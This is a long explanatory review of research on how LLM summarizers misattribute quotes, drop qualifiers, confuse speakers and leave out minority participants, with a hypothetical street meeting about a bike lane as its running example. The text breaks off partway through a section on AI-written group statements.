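Researchers described contextual inference as a distinct error only after LLMs began to write summaries. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024) had people mark the unsupported passages in dialogue summaries written by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. The LLMs often made this error, adding details that fitted the conversation but were not fully supported by it. Older summarization models did not do this. The automatic error detectors of the time struggled to find such additions, though two prompting methods introduced in the paper did better.

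Summarizers newer than GPT-4 still do this. The closest category in *DIAL-SUMMER* is an explanation from outside the conversation. It is broader than contextual inference because it also covers definitions of terms and corrections of speakers' mistakes, but one typical case is a guess at why someone said something. Llama 3.3 often ended its summaries this way. In one conversation, the assistant said it had clicked the "Play" button and asked whether the human would like to try. The summary added that this implied a misunderstanding about how to share playlists.

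A summary of the street meeting could easily end with "suggesting that a compromise is within reach," even though nobody proposed one. People are less likely to object to this line because it sounds generous to everyone, but it implies that all four people are willing to bargain, which none of them said.

Such additions may now be easier to find. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well at spotting outside explanations as at spotting swapped speakers. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2024 result because the definitions and conversations differ.

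### Misquotation in answers about the news

Readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's exact words, so errors inside them are more serious and easier to prove. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest audit of such errors, comes from journalism. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. They put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then compared the answers with the sources the assistants cited.

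Of 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained direct quotes. About 126 of these (12 percent) had significant problems with the quotes, which is nearly 5 percent of all answers. Among answers with quotes, the rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which also quoted least.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes quotes that an assistant made up, real quotes whose wording it altered, and accurate quotes that it credited to the wrong person. In an example of misattribution, the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States. ChatGPT answered that President Volodymyr Zelensky had called the deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.

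Perplexity altered a quote when the BBC asked it why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike. Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, had objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This keeps the sum and the general sense, but "drastic" is milder than "savage", and "compensation" suggests the union wanted money, while "mitigation" could include phasing in the cuts or finding people other jobs. An employer reading the altered version might prepare the wrong offer. The same answer contained two more quotes, from the union and the city council, that the journalists could not find anywhere.

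In a third case, which resembles what happened to Asha, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then the Canadian prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian journalist who checked the answer thought the error probably came from their paraphrase. If the neighbours keep repeating Ben's version, an AI summarizer could likewise quote Asha as saying "kill the lane".

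About 6 percent of all the answers also had significant problems separating opinion from fact or crediting opinions correctly.

- Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics. SVT had only reported the criticism, much as Dev had only reported what people say about shopkeepers.
- Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk and a Nazi salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. The same reasoning would turn Ben's silence about the disabled bays into a statement that nobody needs them.
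- In an answer about why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity ran together claims from opposing sides of the war without showing which side made which.
- Czech law neither prohibits nor expressly permits surrogacy. Perplexity reported a ban, which is the mistake a summarizer makes when it turns Carla's "neither" into "against".

The audit has limits as evidence about summaries. The assistants searched the web and combined several sources, whereas a meeting summarizer works from one transcript and has fewer ways to go wrong. The reviewers worked for organizations with a direct interest in how AI companies use their journalism. The share of answers they rated as having serious quote problems ranged from 2 to 25 percent between broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists were stricter. Individual cases like the Svyrydenko quote don't depend on a reviewer's strictness, because the article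 shows who said it.

AI answers seem to be getting better at separating opinion from fact. In the BBC's own first round, with answers from December 2024, 12 percent had significant problems doing this, and by mid-2025 this had fallen to 3 percent. The comparison is rough, since it rests on 362 and 237 answers and the BBC used different versions of some products. Quotations are harder to compare. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, reported that 13 percent of the quotes taken from BBC articles in the first round were altered or missing from the article, but that is a share of quotes, while the later 12 percent is a share of answers that contain quotes.

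EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. The audit included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced several times, so the rates may no longer hold.

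### Lost qualifiers

Dev supports the lane only on a condition, and a summary that leaves it out would mislead the council into counting Dev as a supporter already. The best evidence on how often models drop qualifiers comes from summaries of scientific texts rather than heated disputes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, as when "the treatment helped patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment helps patients".

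Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including the Llama 3.3 70B that wrote the summaries for *DIAL-SUMMER*, did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in summaries by people.

The study shows that models tend to drop limits from scientific findings, where careful readers want them kept. How often they drop conditions in a dispute is still unknown, and the two kinds of qualifier differ. "In this trial" limits how far a finding extends, and readers often expect a summary to state the general lesson. Dev's "if we get loading hours" is a term he is setting, and a model may well recognize it as the point of his sentence.

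In one case from the news audit, ChatGPT left out a qualifier and made a large share look small. It wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events researchers analysed in 2024, which is 11 percent. According to the article it cited, only 29 of the events had enough data for a conclusion, so the share was 25 out of 29, or 86 percent.

The same thing can happen when a summarizer counts people. "Only one of the four speakers backed the lane" is true of the street meeting, since only Dev said he did, subject to his condition. But Carla was waiting for evidence, Asha said she was not against it, and Ben never gave his own view. A council officer who reads "one of four" will assume the other three opposed the lane, though it may be that none of them did.

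### When a model listens to the meeting

Many meetings reach a summarizer as recordings. Either one program produces a transcript with speaker labels and a language model reads it, or a single audio model processes the audio directly. In both cases, the system has to identify who is speaking.

*MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that take audio directly as input. It used 2,300 multiple-choice questions about one- to five-minute clips from phone calls, meetings, podcasts and films, in English and Chinese. Every question had three wrong options, each designed to reveal a different mistake. One credited something from the conversation to the wrong speaker, one contained plausible material that nobody had said, and one stated that it was impossible to tell.

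The table shows three of the models on the harder questions, which involve reasoning about several speakers.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong speaker | Unsupported content | "Impossible to tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 38% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| MiMoAudio | 64% | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The last three columns give the rates that Sun and colleagues report for each type of error. These rates don't add up to 1, even when answers in the wrong format are included, so it is safer to compare them with one another than to read them as exact shares. When the weakest of these models failed, its answer was usually that it couldn't tell. The strongest chose the wrong speaker about six times as often as it chose unsupported content.

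Confusing speakers makes up a larger share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, but the model made far fewer errors overall, so this doesn't mean that better models confuse speakers more often. The design of the test probably contributes to the larger share too. A model that follows the conversation can rule out an option nobody said, but the wrong-speaker option is harder to rule out because it contains something that was said.

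The change has both benefits and drawbacks for anyone who relies on such a model for minutes. When a model marks the speaker as unknown, someone can see the gap and fill it in, but when it confidently attributes Carla's words to Asha, nothing in the minutes reveals the error.

Two of the tasks come close to summarizing a dispute. Given four summaries to choose from, Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct one 84 percent of the time for one speaker's viewpoint and 85 percent of the time for several speakers' viewpoints, although choosing a summary is different from writing one. Gemini models also helped to write the questions, which may have favoured them. Most of the source audio came from films, where actors interrupt each other less than people do in real arguments.

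Accuracy also depended on how a question identified the speaker. Gemini 3 Flash answered 76 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when they gave only a time span, and 92 percent when they combined several cues, such as the time and some of the speaker's words. This suggests that a summarizer would be more likely to credit the right speaker if its transcript included names, times and exact words rather than only one of these.

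### Why models credit the wrong person

Mishearing is the cause that researchers have tested most directly. They measure transcripts by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If software transcribes Asha's first sentence as "I am against the bike lane", it has reversed her position by missing one word in seven, an error rate of 14 percent. This measure also doesn't count wrong names, so a transcript with every word correct but Ben's sentence under Asha's name would have an error rate of zero. A stricter version groups the words by speaker before comparing them.

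Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *M3-SLU*, isolated the effect of transcription by giving the same model transcripts of different quality. Their recordings came from dinner parties, business meetings, scripted television and prepared dialogues, in segments mostly one to three minutes long. In one task, the model had to give a specific detail that a speaker had mentioned. In the other, it had to judge whether two remarks or actions came from the same person. For the street meeting, a question of the second kind might be "Is the one who asked for a traffic count the same one who asked for loading hours?" Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got the following results.

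| Transcript | Finding the detail | Same person or not |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with correct speakers | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| AssemblyAI, a commercial service | 91.9% | 54.5% |
| DiariZen and Whisper, open software | 78.6% | 56.2% |

Transcription errors mattered for the first task, where the worst transcript lowered the model's score by 17 percentage points. On the second task, the model stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, whichever transcript it had. Even when the transcript showed exactly who had said what, the model failed to match remarks to people, so transcription errors can't be the whole explanation.

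Model size also seems to matter. Mistral 24B, which is three times as large, reached 65.4 percent on the second task using the open software's flawed transcripts. No system in the study exceeded 70 percent, but all the models that read transcripts were small, and the task may be easy for today's leading models. Kwon and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on audio alone. These scored 51 and 54 percent, on a sample of only 100 recordings.

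Another possible cause is the distance between a speaker's name and their words. A transcript usually gives the name once, at the start of a turn. If Asha talked for five minutes and mentioned Ben several times, "Ben" would be the nearest name to much of what she said, and a model that relied on nearness would credit him with some of it. None of these experiments varied this distance alone, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess. A simple test would be to repeat the speaker's name before every sentence and see whether the errors fall.

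The single-user format of chat systems may add to the difficulty. Chen and colleagues warn that an assistant can treat a third party's speech as the user's own. If Ben pastes in the transcript and asks for a summary, the model may attribute the whole text to him because he sent it. They describe this as a risk of designing assistants around one user, but don't measure how much it contributes to errors in summaries.

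Models may also credit a statement to whoever seems most likely to have made it. Zelensky appears in far more articles about Ukraine than Svyrydenko does, so a model that relied on its training would tend to credit him with her quote. Such a model would also tend to credit a remark about parking to Dev because it associates shopkeepers with concerns about parking. ChatGPT's one error can't establish that this is the cause, since it might have made the same mistake with two unknown officials.

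Researchers could test whether expectations about speakers affect a summarizer's attributions by exchanging the speakers' names and occupations in a transcript but leaving every remark in place. In one version, a shopkeeper would ask for loading hours and a cyclist would ask for a traffic count. In the other, their requests would be reversed. If expectations play no part, the summarizer should confuse the speakers equally often in both versions. If it makes more errors when the cyclist asks for loading hours, its attributions are influenced by what such people usually say. That would be a serious fault in a mediator, because it would most often misreport people who departed from their own side's usual position.

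## Giving every participant a place in the summary

A summary of the street meeting could read, "Asha said she is not against the lane but objects to losing the disabled bays. Ben said she wants to kill it. Dev backs the lane if it comes with loading hours." Every sentence is accurate and names the right person, but the summary leaves out Carla, who was waiting for a traffic count. A council officer who relies on it may schedule the vote before anyone has done one.

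A summary includes a participant if a reader can learn that person's stated position from it. Accuracy is separate because it concerns only what the summary reports. Inclusion and accuracy can conflict, since a summarizer that leaves people out has fewer chances to misreport them. Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements, because a person who was left out has no sentence to point to.

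Every short summary leaves something out, so one omission doesn't show bias. Inclusion bias occurs when summaries repeatedly leave out the same kinds of people or views. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) contrast it with hallucination bias, in which a summarizer systematically invents or misattributes content for members of some groups. They take the distinction from earlier research on news summaries.

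### What counts as a fair share

Suppose ten residents come to a second meeting about the lane. Six support it because it would make the school run safer, and three because it would bring trade to the shops. The tenth, Elena, opposes it because ambulances stop where the lane would go. A summarizer with 100 words could divide those words among the residents in several ways.

| Rule | Words for supporters | Words for Elena | Drawback |
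|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space per speaker | 90 | 10 | The summary mentions the school run six times |
| Space in proportion to support | 90 | 10 | In a 20-word summary, Elena gets two words |
| Equal space per side | 50 | 50 | Readers may think the residents were evenly divided |
| Equal space per reason | 67 | 33 | The result depends on how the summarizer counts reasons |

Equal space per speaker and space in proportion to support give the same result here because everyone speaks only for themselves. If Elena brought a petition with 40 other signatures, she would represent 41 of 50 people, and the proportional rule would give her side 82 words, while equal space per speaker would still give her 10.

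*Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) defines proportional representation as giving each group the same share of the summary's content as it has of the source's, so a resident who talked for half the meeting would get half the summary. The researchers also asked six people to judge summaries of tweets, some balanced and some taken entirely from one group. The readers could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but sometimes they seemed to care about the balance between groups of writers and sometimes about whether the summary covered the different opinions.

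Developers have made different choices too. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, uses evaluation instructions that say a good summary gives "comparable space to different political viewpoints". That would favour an even split between Elena and the nine supporters. *Who Speaks Matters* (2026) describes a summarizer for the Italian parliament that is designed to represent every parliamentary group, however often its members speak, without over-representing isolated interventions. A lone dissenter in parliament may still get a place as a member of a group, but Elena has no group, so a system built on the same principles might treat her objection as an isolated intervention.

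Repetition creates a problem for any rule based on shares of text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, give the example of a product with 67 percent positive reviews, most of which discuss the same two topics, and 33 percent negative reviews spread evenly over four topics. A summary that matches those percentages has to repeat the praise. A better summary makes each point once, and a language model can use words like "most" and "a few" to show how common it is.

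They therefore propose a measure called Equal Coverage, which asks whether people in each group have the same chance of finding their view in the summary:

EC = (1/K) × Σ |p − pₖ|

K is the number of groups. For group k, pₖ is the average probability that a comment from that group entails a sentence of the summary, and p is the same average across all comments. A score of 0 means the groups have equal coverage, and higher scores mean less fairness.

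Suppose the summary of the second meeting has one sentence about the school run, one about trade and one about ambulances. Each resident's comment supports one sentence in three, so p and both group averages are 1/3, and EC is 0. If the summarizer drops the sentence about ambulances, the supporters' average becomes 0.5, Elena's becomes 0 and the overall average is 0.45:

EC = ½ × (|0.45 − 0.5| + |0.45 − 0|) = 0.25

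If the summary drops the sentence about trade instead, EC is only about 0.08, although three people are missing rather than one. The measure compares supporters with opponents, so an omission within a larger group has little effect on the score. A summary that covered nobody would score a perfect 0, so a developer who uses this measure also needs to check how many people the summary covers.

A companion measure, Coverage Parity, measures bias across many summaries. Suppose one program slightly favours drivers in all twenty meeting summaries, while another favours drivers in ten and cyclists in ten. Their average Equal Coverage scores could be identical, although only the first program is biased. Coverage Parity includes the direction of each difference, so opposite differences cancel out. Nearly all of the thirteen models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested over-represented some groups.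 *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses the same two measures.

For a small meeting, the best rule is probably to include every distinct position once and state how many people hold it. For example, a summary could read, "Nine of the ten speakers back the lane, six for a safer school run and three for more trade. Elena opposes it because ambulances stop there." Elena's position takes up over a quarter of the 26 words, but readers are unlikely to think a quarter of the room agreed with her, because the summary gives the numbers.

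This rule has limits. If 2,000 residents write in with 300 distinct points, the summarizer needs a cutoff, and it should tell readers what the cutoff is and how many comments fell below it. The number of people who hold a view also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. If Elena is wrong and ambulances stop on another street, the summary can still report her claim, but a reader may need a note from someone who has checked it.

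### Measuring who is missing

Cunningham and colleagues used 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 debates in the European Parliament, held in 2005 and 2006. They chose old debates because they wanted every speech in both its original language and English, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's small Gemma 3 each wrote summaries using four methods.

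1. The model reads the whole debate and writes a summary.
2. It does the same, with an added instruction to give equal attention to all speakers.
3. It first summarizes each speech on its own, under the headings headline, issue, position, argument, proposal and quotes. It then combines these notes into a summary of the debate.
4. It summarizes each speech in the same way, then writes separate summaries of all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals. It combines those four into the final text.

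With two versions of each debate, this produced 2,000 summaries.

The researchers use a toy debate to show that standard scores for summaries would not have shown who was missing. John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The researchers scored four summaries with two common measures. ROUGE-2 counts how many of the source's two-word sequences reappear in the summary, and BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning. The last column gives the scores from their own method.

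| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard measures rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's positions and one that leaves a person out. The measures compare each summary with the debate as a whole, and the reversed summary still contains mostly the right words. A developer who chose a summarizer by these scores could end up with one that copies sentences and attributes them to the wrong people.

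The researchers' remedy is to test whether a reader could recover each person's view from the summary alone. At the street meeting, it would work like this:

1. A separate model receives the finished summary and the name "Carla", without the transcript.
2. It writes down the issues, position, arguments and proposals that the summary credits to Carla.
3. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with what Carla said.
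4. The program repeats this for everyone and averages the scores.

If the summary leaves Carla out, no one can reconstruct her position from it. If it attributes her request for a traffic count to Dev, the request will be missing from the reconstruction of her position and will appear in the reconstruction of his, even though he never made it.

The method also uses the two parts of BERTScore to separate omission from distortion. Recall measures how much of the speech reappears in the reconstruction, so low recall indicates omission. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction has support in the speech, so low precision indicates distortion. The researchers gave a speaker missing from the summary a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, because a summary that leaves someone out contains no false claims about them.

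To check the reconstruction step, the researchers repeated it with four models on 147 speeches. The scores correlated at 0.74 or higher for every pair of models. Three experts also examined what the chosen model, Qwen3, extracted for 30 speakers and judged it accurate and complete in 96 percent of their assessments.

This shows that the model can find what a summary reports about a person, but the comparison with the speech is less reliable. In the doughnut example, the fair paraphrase scores 0.56, only slightly above the reversed positions at 0.50. BERTScore may also miss a reversal that changes very few words. If Asha said "I am not against the bike lane", a summary saying "Asha is against the bike lane" could still score well. The method is therefore better at detecting missing people than misrepresented positions.

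### Speaking order

When the models summarized a whole debate at once, they represented some speakers much better than others, depending on when each person spoke. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 came closest to representing everyone equally. Earlier research had found that models make less use of material in the middle of a long input, a problem called "lost in the middle".

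Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is a speaker's expected score and x is their place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The logit function, log(μ / (1 − μ)), keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. A negative β₁ with a positive β₂ produces a U shape, with the lowest scores towards the middle. The table gives the scores that the published coefficients imply for speakers at the start, middle and end.

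| Model | Whole debate at once | Speech by speech, then by theme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, a person who spoke at the start scored more than two and a half times as high as one who spoke in the middle. Summarizing each speech first and then combining the summaries by theme narrowed that gap considerably, and nearly removed it for Phi-4 and Gemma 3. In the larger models, the gap narrowed partly because early speakers scored lower. The two small models represented everyone poorly with both methods.

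Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order for any of them. It also made GPT-5's summaries worse. The coefficients imply that its score for a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The study doesn't explain why, but GPT-5 may have mentioned more people while writing less about what each had said.

Summarizing each speech separately probably helps because each speaker then gets the model's full attention once, at the start of a short input. But the model can still leave people out when it combines the notes. When Phi-4 combined them in one step, without sorting them by theme, the coefficients imply scores of 0.17 for speakers at the start, 0.08 for those in the middle and 0.55 for those at the end. Late speakers gained a lot and those in the middle gained nothing. For the small models, sorting by theme seems to have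 been the decisive step.

The headings may matter as well. An earlier study found that summarizing in stages improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but worsened those of other kinds of text. Cunningham and colleagues took their headings from research on political bargaining so that each part of a speech would make sense by itself and could be compared with the matching part of another speech.

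The method could cause new errors in a neighbourhood quarrel. A speech in the European Parliament usually makes sense on its own, but a remark like "That isn't what I said" depends on what came before it. Sorting by theme could also separate a position from its condition. If the model filed "backs the lane" under Dev's position and "loading hours" under his proposals, the summary of positions would list him as an unconditional supporter. A developer could reduce both risks by giving the model each remark together with those before it, and by telling it to keep conditions in the position entry.

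The 50 parliamentary debates were also much longer than the street meeting, averaging about 25 speeches each. The effect of speaking order in a conversation between four people is unknown.

### Language and party

In the Claude models' summaries, members who spoke languages other than English scored lower than those who spoke English. The researchers grouped the languages by how many Wikipedia articles exist in each, as a rough guide to how much of the language the models had seen in training. The penalty remained when the models read the official English translations, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. Summarizing speech by speech mostly didn't help either. Language had a smaller effect than speaking order, and it had no visible effect in the two small models, which represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate so badly that their scores had little room to fall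 further.

Some of this penalty may come from the measurement. The program compared every English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that may be less reliable for less common languages. An English summary of a Maltese speech might therefore score lower than an equally good summary of an English speech. The researchers mention this limitation, the small number of speeches in the rarer languages, and the possibility that the official translations, many of which went through a third language, had already lost information.

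The party results are more relevant to disputes. The Claude models' summaries represented members of left-of-centre parties better than members of other parties. Phi-4 showed the same tendency, but only after the stepwise method reduced the effect of speaking order. Before that, it left out so many people because of when they spoke that no difference between parties was visible. A developer who fixes one source of omission should therefore test again for others.

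The difference between parties was mainly in recall, with the summaries including more of what left-of-centre members had said. There was little sign that they misreported other members. A reader could therefore find no errors in the sentences about a conservative member and still get a less complete account of the conservative case.

This finding has two weaknesses. Because missing speakers count as perfectly precise, a party whose members are often left out gets a higher precision score, which could hide distortion of the members who do appear. The analysis accounted for speaking order but not for the length or style of the speeches. If left-of-centre members tended to make more specific proposals, a summarizer that was more likely to include specific proposals would favour those members even if it had no political leaning.

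### Deciding what to include before writing

The stepwise method still lets the language model decide what goes into the final text. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) use a formula for that decision instead. They argue that models smooth over disagreement as they write, suggesting a consensus that doesn't exist. In their system, a model first records each person's opinion on each topic as positive or negative. The formula then merges the opinions, and a model turns the result into prose.

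The formula looks for the overall verdict that is closest to what the individuals said:

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

Here ω is a possible verdict, Kᵢ is the set of opinions held by person i, d measures how far the verdict is from those opinions, and f combines the distances into one number, D. The system picks the verdict with the lowest D and averages the verdicts if there is a tie.

The choice of f changes how much weight Elena's objection gets. If f adds up the distances, "for the lane" contradicts one person and "against" contradicts nine, so the verdict is "for" and her objection is lost before the summary is written. If f takes the largest distance instead, both verdicts score 1, because each completely contradicts at least one person. The system would then average them and report mixed opinions, as though the residents were evenly divided. A formula makes the rule for fair shares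 explicit, but someone still has to choose the rule. Neither choice of f is suitable for minutes, which should report both positions without merging them.

Aghaebe and colleagues tested the system on film reviews, where readers want an overall verdict. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without the formula, while other models did much worse. Weaker models came close to the stronger ones when they used the formula.

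### Summaries of public consultations

A public consultation may receive thousands of comments, and each commenter can reasonably expect the report to include their view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing whether AI summaries do so.

The researchers chose ten questions, five of which offered two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in total. Five models then produced 750 summaries from sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

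- how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness)
- how much useful information it gave
- how balanced it was
- whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

They also compared it with a second summary.

Asking people whether a summary reflects their perspective is a sensible way to measure inclusion, but it is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. It takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of the four points. On ratings not used in training, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20.

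DeliberationJudge's advantage was smaller on representativeness, the rating closest to inclusion, when the general models were given rated examples in their prompts. With five examples, GPT-5's representativeness ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge's.

DeliberationJudge also did much worse on new subjects. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for two more questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation fell to 0.20 on representativeness and to 0.05, or almost none, on informativeness. So a council couldn't assume that it would work on comments about a bike lane.

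The researchers used this judge to score summaries that 18 models wrote of sets of 10 to 300 opinions. Averaged over the four points, the scores ranged only from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 and then levelled off.

### Minority opinions

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who answered "yes" as the minority.

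All the models represented this minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers attribute the difference to how few people described themselves as a minority on tariffs, which made those people easier to overlook.

People can be wrong about how common their opinions are, so the researchers also identified minorities statistically. A program converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the opinions whose numbers were far from the rest. Across all ten original questions, these unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others on average. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. As a control, the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of the same size and found a gap of about 0.001.

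The control shows that the gap isn't caused simply by dividing people into a small group and a large one, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the judge. DeliberationJudge was trained on ordinary opinions as well as unusual ones, and it might give low scores to oddly worded or off-topic comments even when the summary covers them. Random groups contain few such comments, so the control wouldn't reveal this fault. The researchers could test for it by writing summaries that include the unusual opinions and checking whether the scores rise to normal.

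In the latest version of the study, the researchers concluded that the order of the comments was not a major source of bias. They examined scores by comment position for GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 30B on up to 1,000 comments and found no consistent pattern. An earlier version had reported that order affected the summaries, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still repeats that finding.

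That doesn't contradict the results from the European Parliament. If 200 people make the same complaint about tariffs, a model can miss the 50 in the middle and still report the complaint. But the parliamentary study looks for each speaker by name, so a member whose speech the model misses counts as left out. Elena is in much the same position as that member because she is the only person to mention ambulances. The choice of models may also matter, since GPT-5 had the weakest order effect in the parliamentary study.

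### What a small gap means for one person

A gap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 sounds minor. But the researchers converted ratings to that scale with the formula

score = (rating + 1) / 8

to make room for the results of the comparisons. A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so ordinary ratings use only half of the scale. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to 0.64 of a point on the scale from 1 to 5, and the average gap for unusual opinions to about 0.3 of a point.

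Even a difference of 0.64 of a point could arise in very different ways. Each person in the minority might find the summary slightly less representative than other people do. Or 16 people in every 100 might go from a 5 to a 1 because the summary ignores them, while the other 84 notice nothing. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth. The judge's ratings can't show this either, because a correlation of 0.47 is too weak to establish with confidence whether a summary left out a particular person.

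Averages are even less informative about a small meeting. A summary of the second meeting that fully covers the nine supporters but omits Elena would score a high 90 percent for speakers included, while leaving out all of the opposition and the only mention of ambulances. A developer testing a summarizer for disputes should report how many people it left out completely, and how often those people were the only ones who held their view.

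## Group statements written by AI mediators

Even a summary that includes Elena reports only what ten residents think separately. If the council wants something the residents can say together, a mediator has to write a group statement, a text meant to express what the whole group can accept without naming who holds which view. A summary should not contain a view nobody stated, but a group statement may consist entirely of new sentences because it is a proposal that each person can accept or reject.

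A group statement can include a person's words or point even if that person doesn't accept it, because the rest of the group may outvote them. If the street meeting adopted "Some of us worry about the disabled bays, but we want the lane built as planned," the statement would include Asha's point although the group had outvoted her. Someone can also accept a statement that contains nothing they said, as Carla could.

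Suppose a mediator proposes this statement: "We want a street where everyone can travel safely and reach the clinic and the shops, and we ask the council to look at the evidence before it decides on the lane." Asha accepts it because patients have to reach the clinic. Carla likes the part about evidence, Dev likes the mention of shops, and Ben doesn't object to safety. The statement doesn't say that the disabled bays should stay. Six months later the council moves them round the corner and points out that Asha agreed to the statement.

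Unanimous acceptance therefore doesn't show that a text includes everyone's position. A more honest statement would read, "We want patients to be able to reach the clinic. We have not agreed on whether the lane may replace the disabled bays outside it." This sounds less like a success, but a council officer reading it would learn that the bays are in dispute.

### The 2022 forerunner

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write such texts. Across training and testing, 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as "Should we re-nationalise the railways?" The model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, wrote 16 candidate statements. A second model, called a reward model, read one person's opinion at a time and predicted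 how far that person would agree with each candidate. A formula then combined the predictions into a score for the group:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average of the uᵢ, and as α grows, W approaches the lowest uᵢ.

| Candidate | Asha | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Lowest |
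|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Build the lane as planned" | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4.75 | 2 |
| "Make the street safe for everyone" | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

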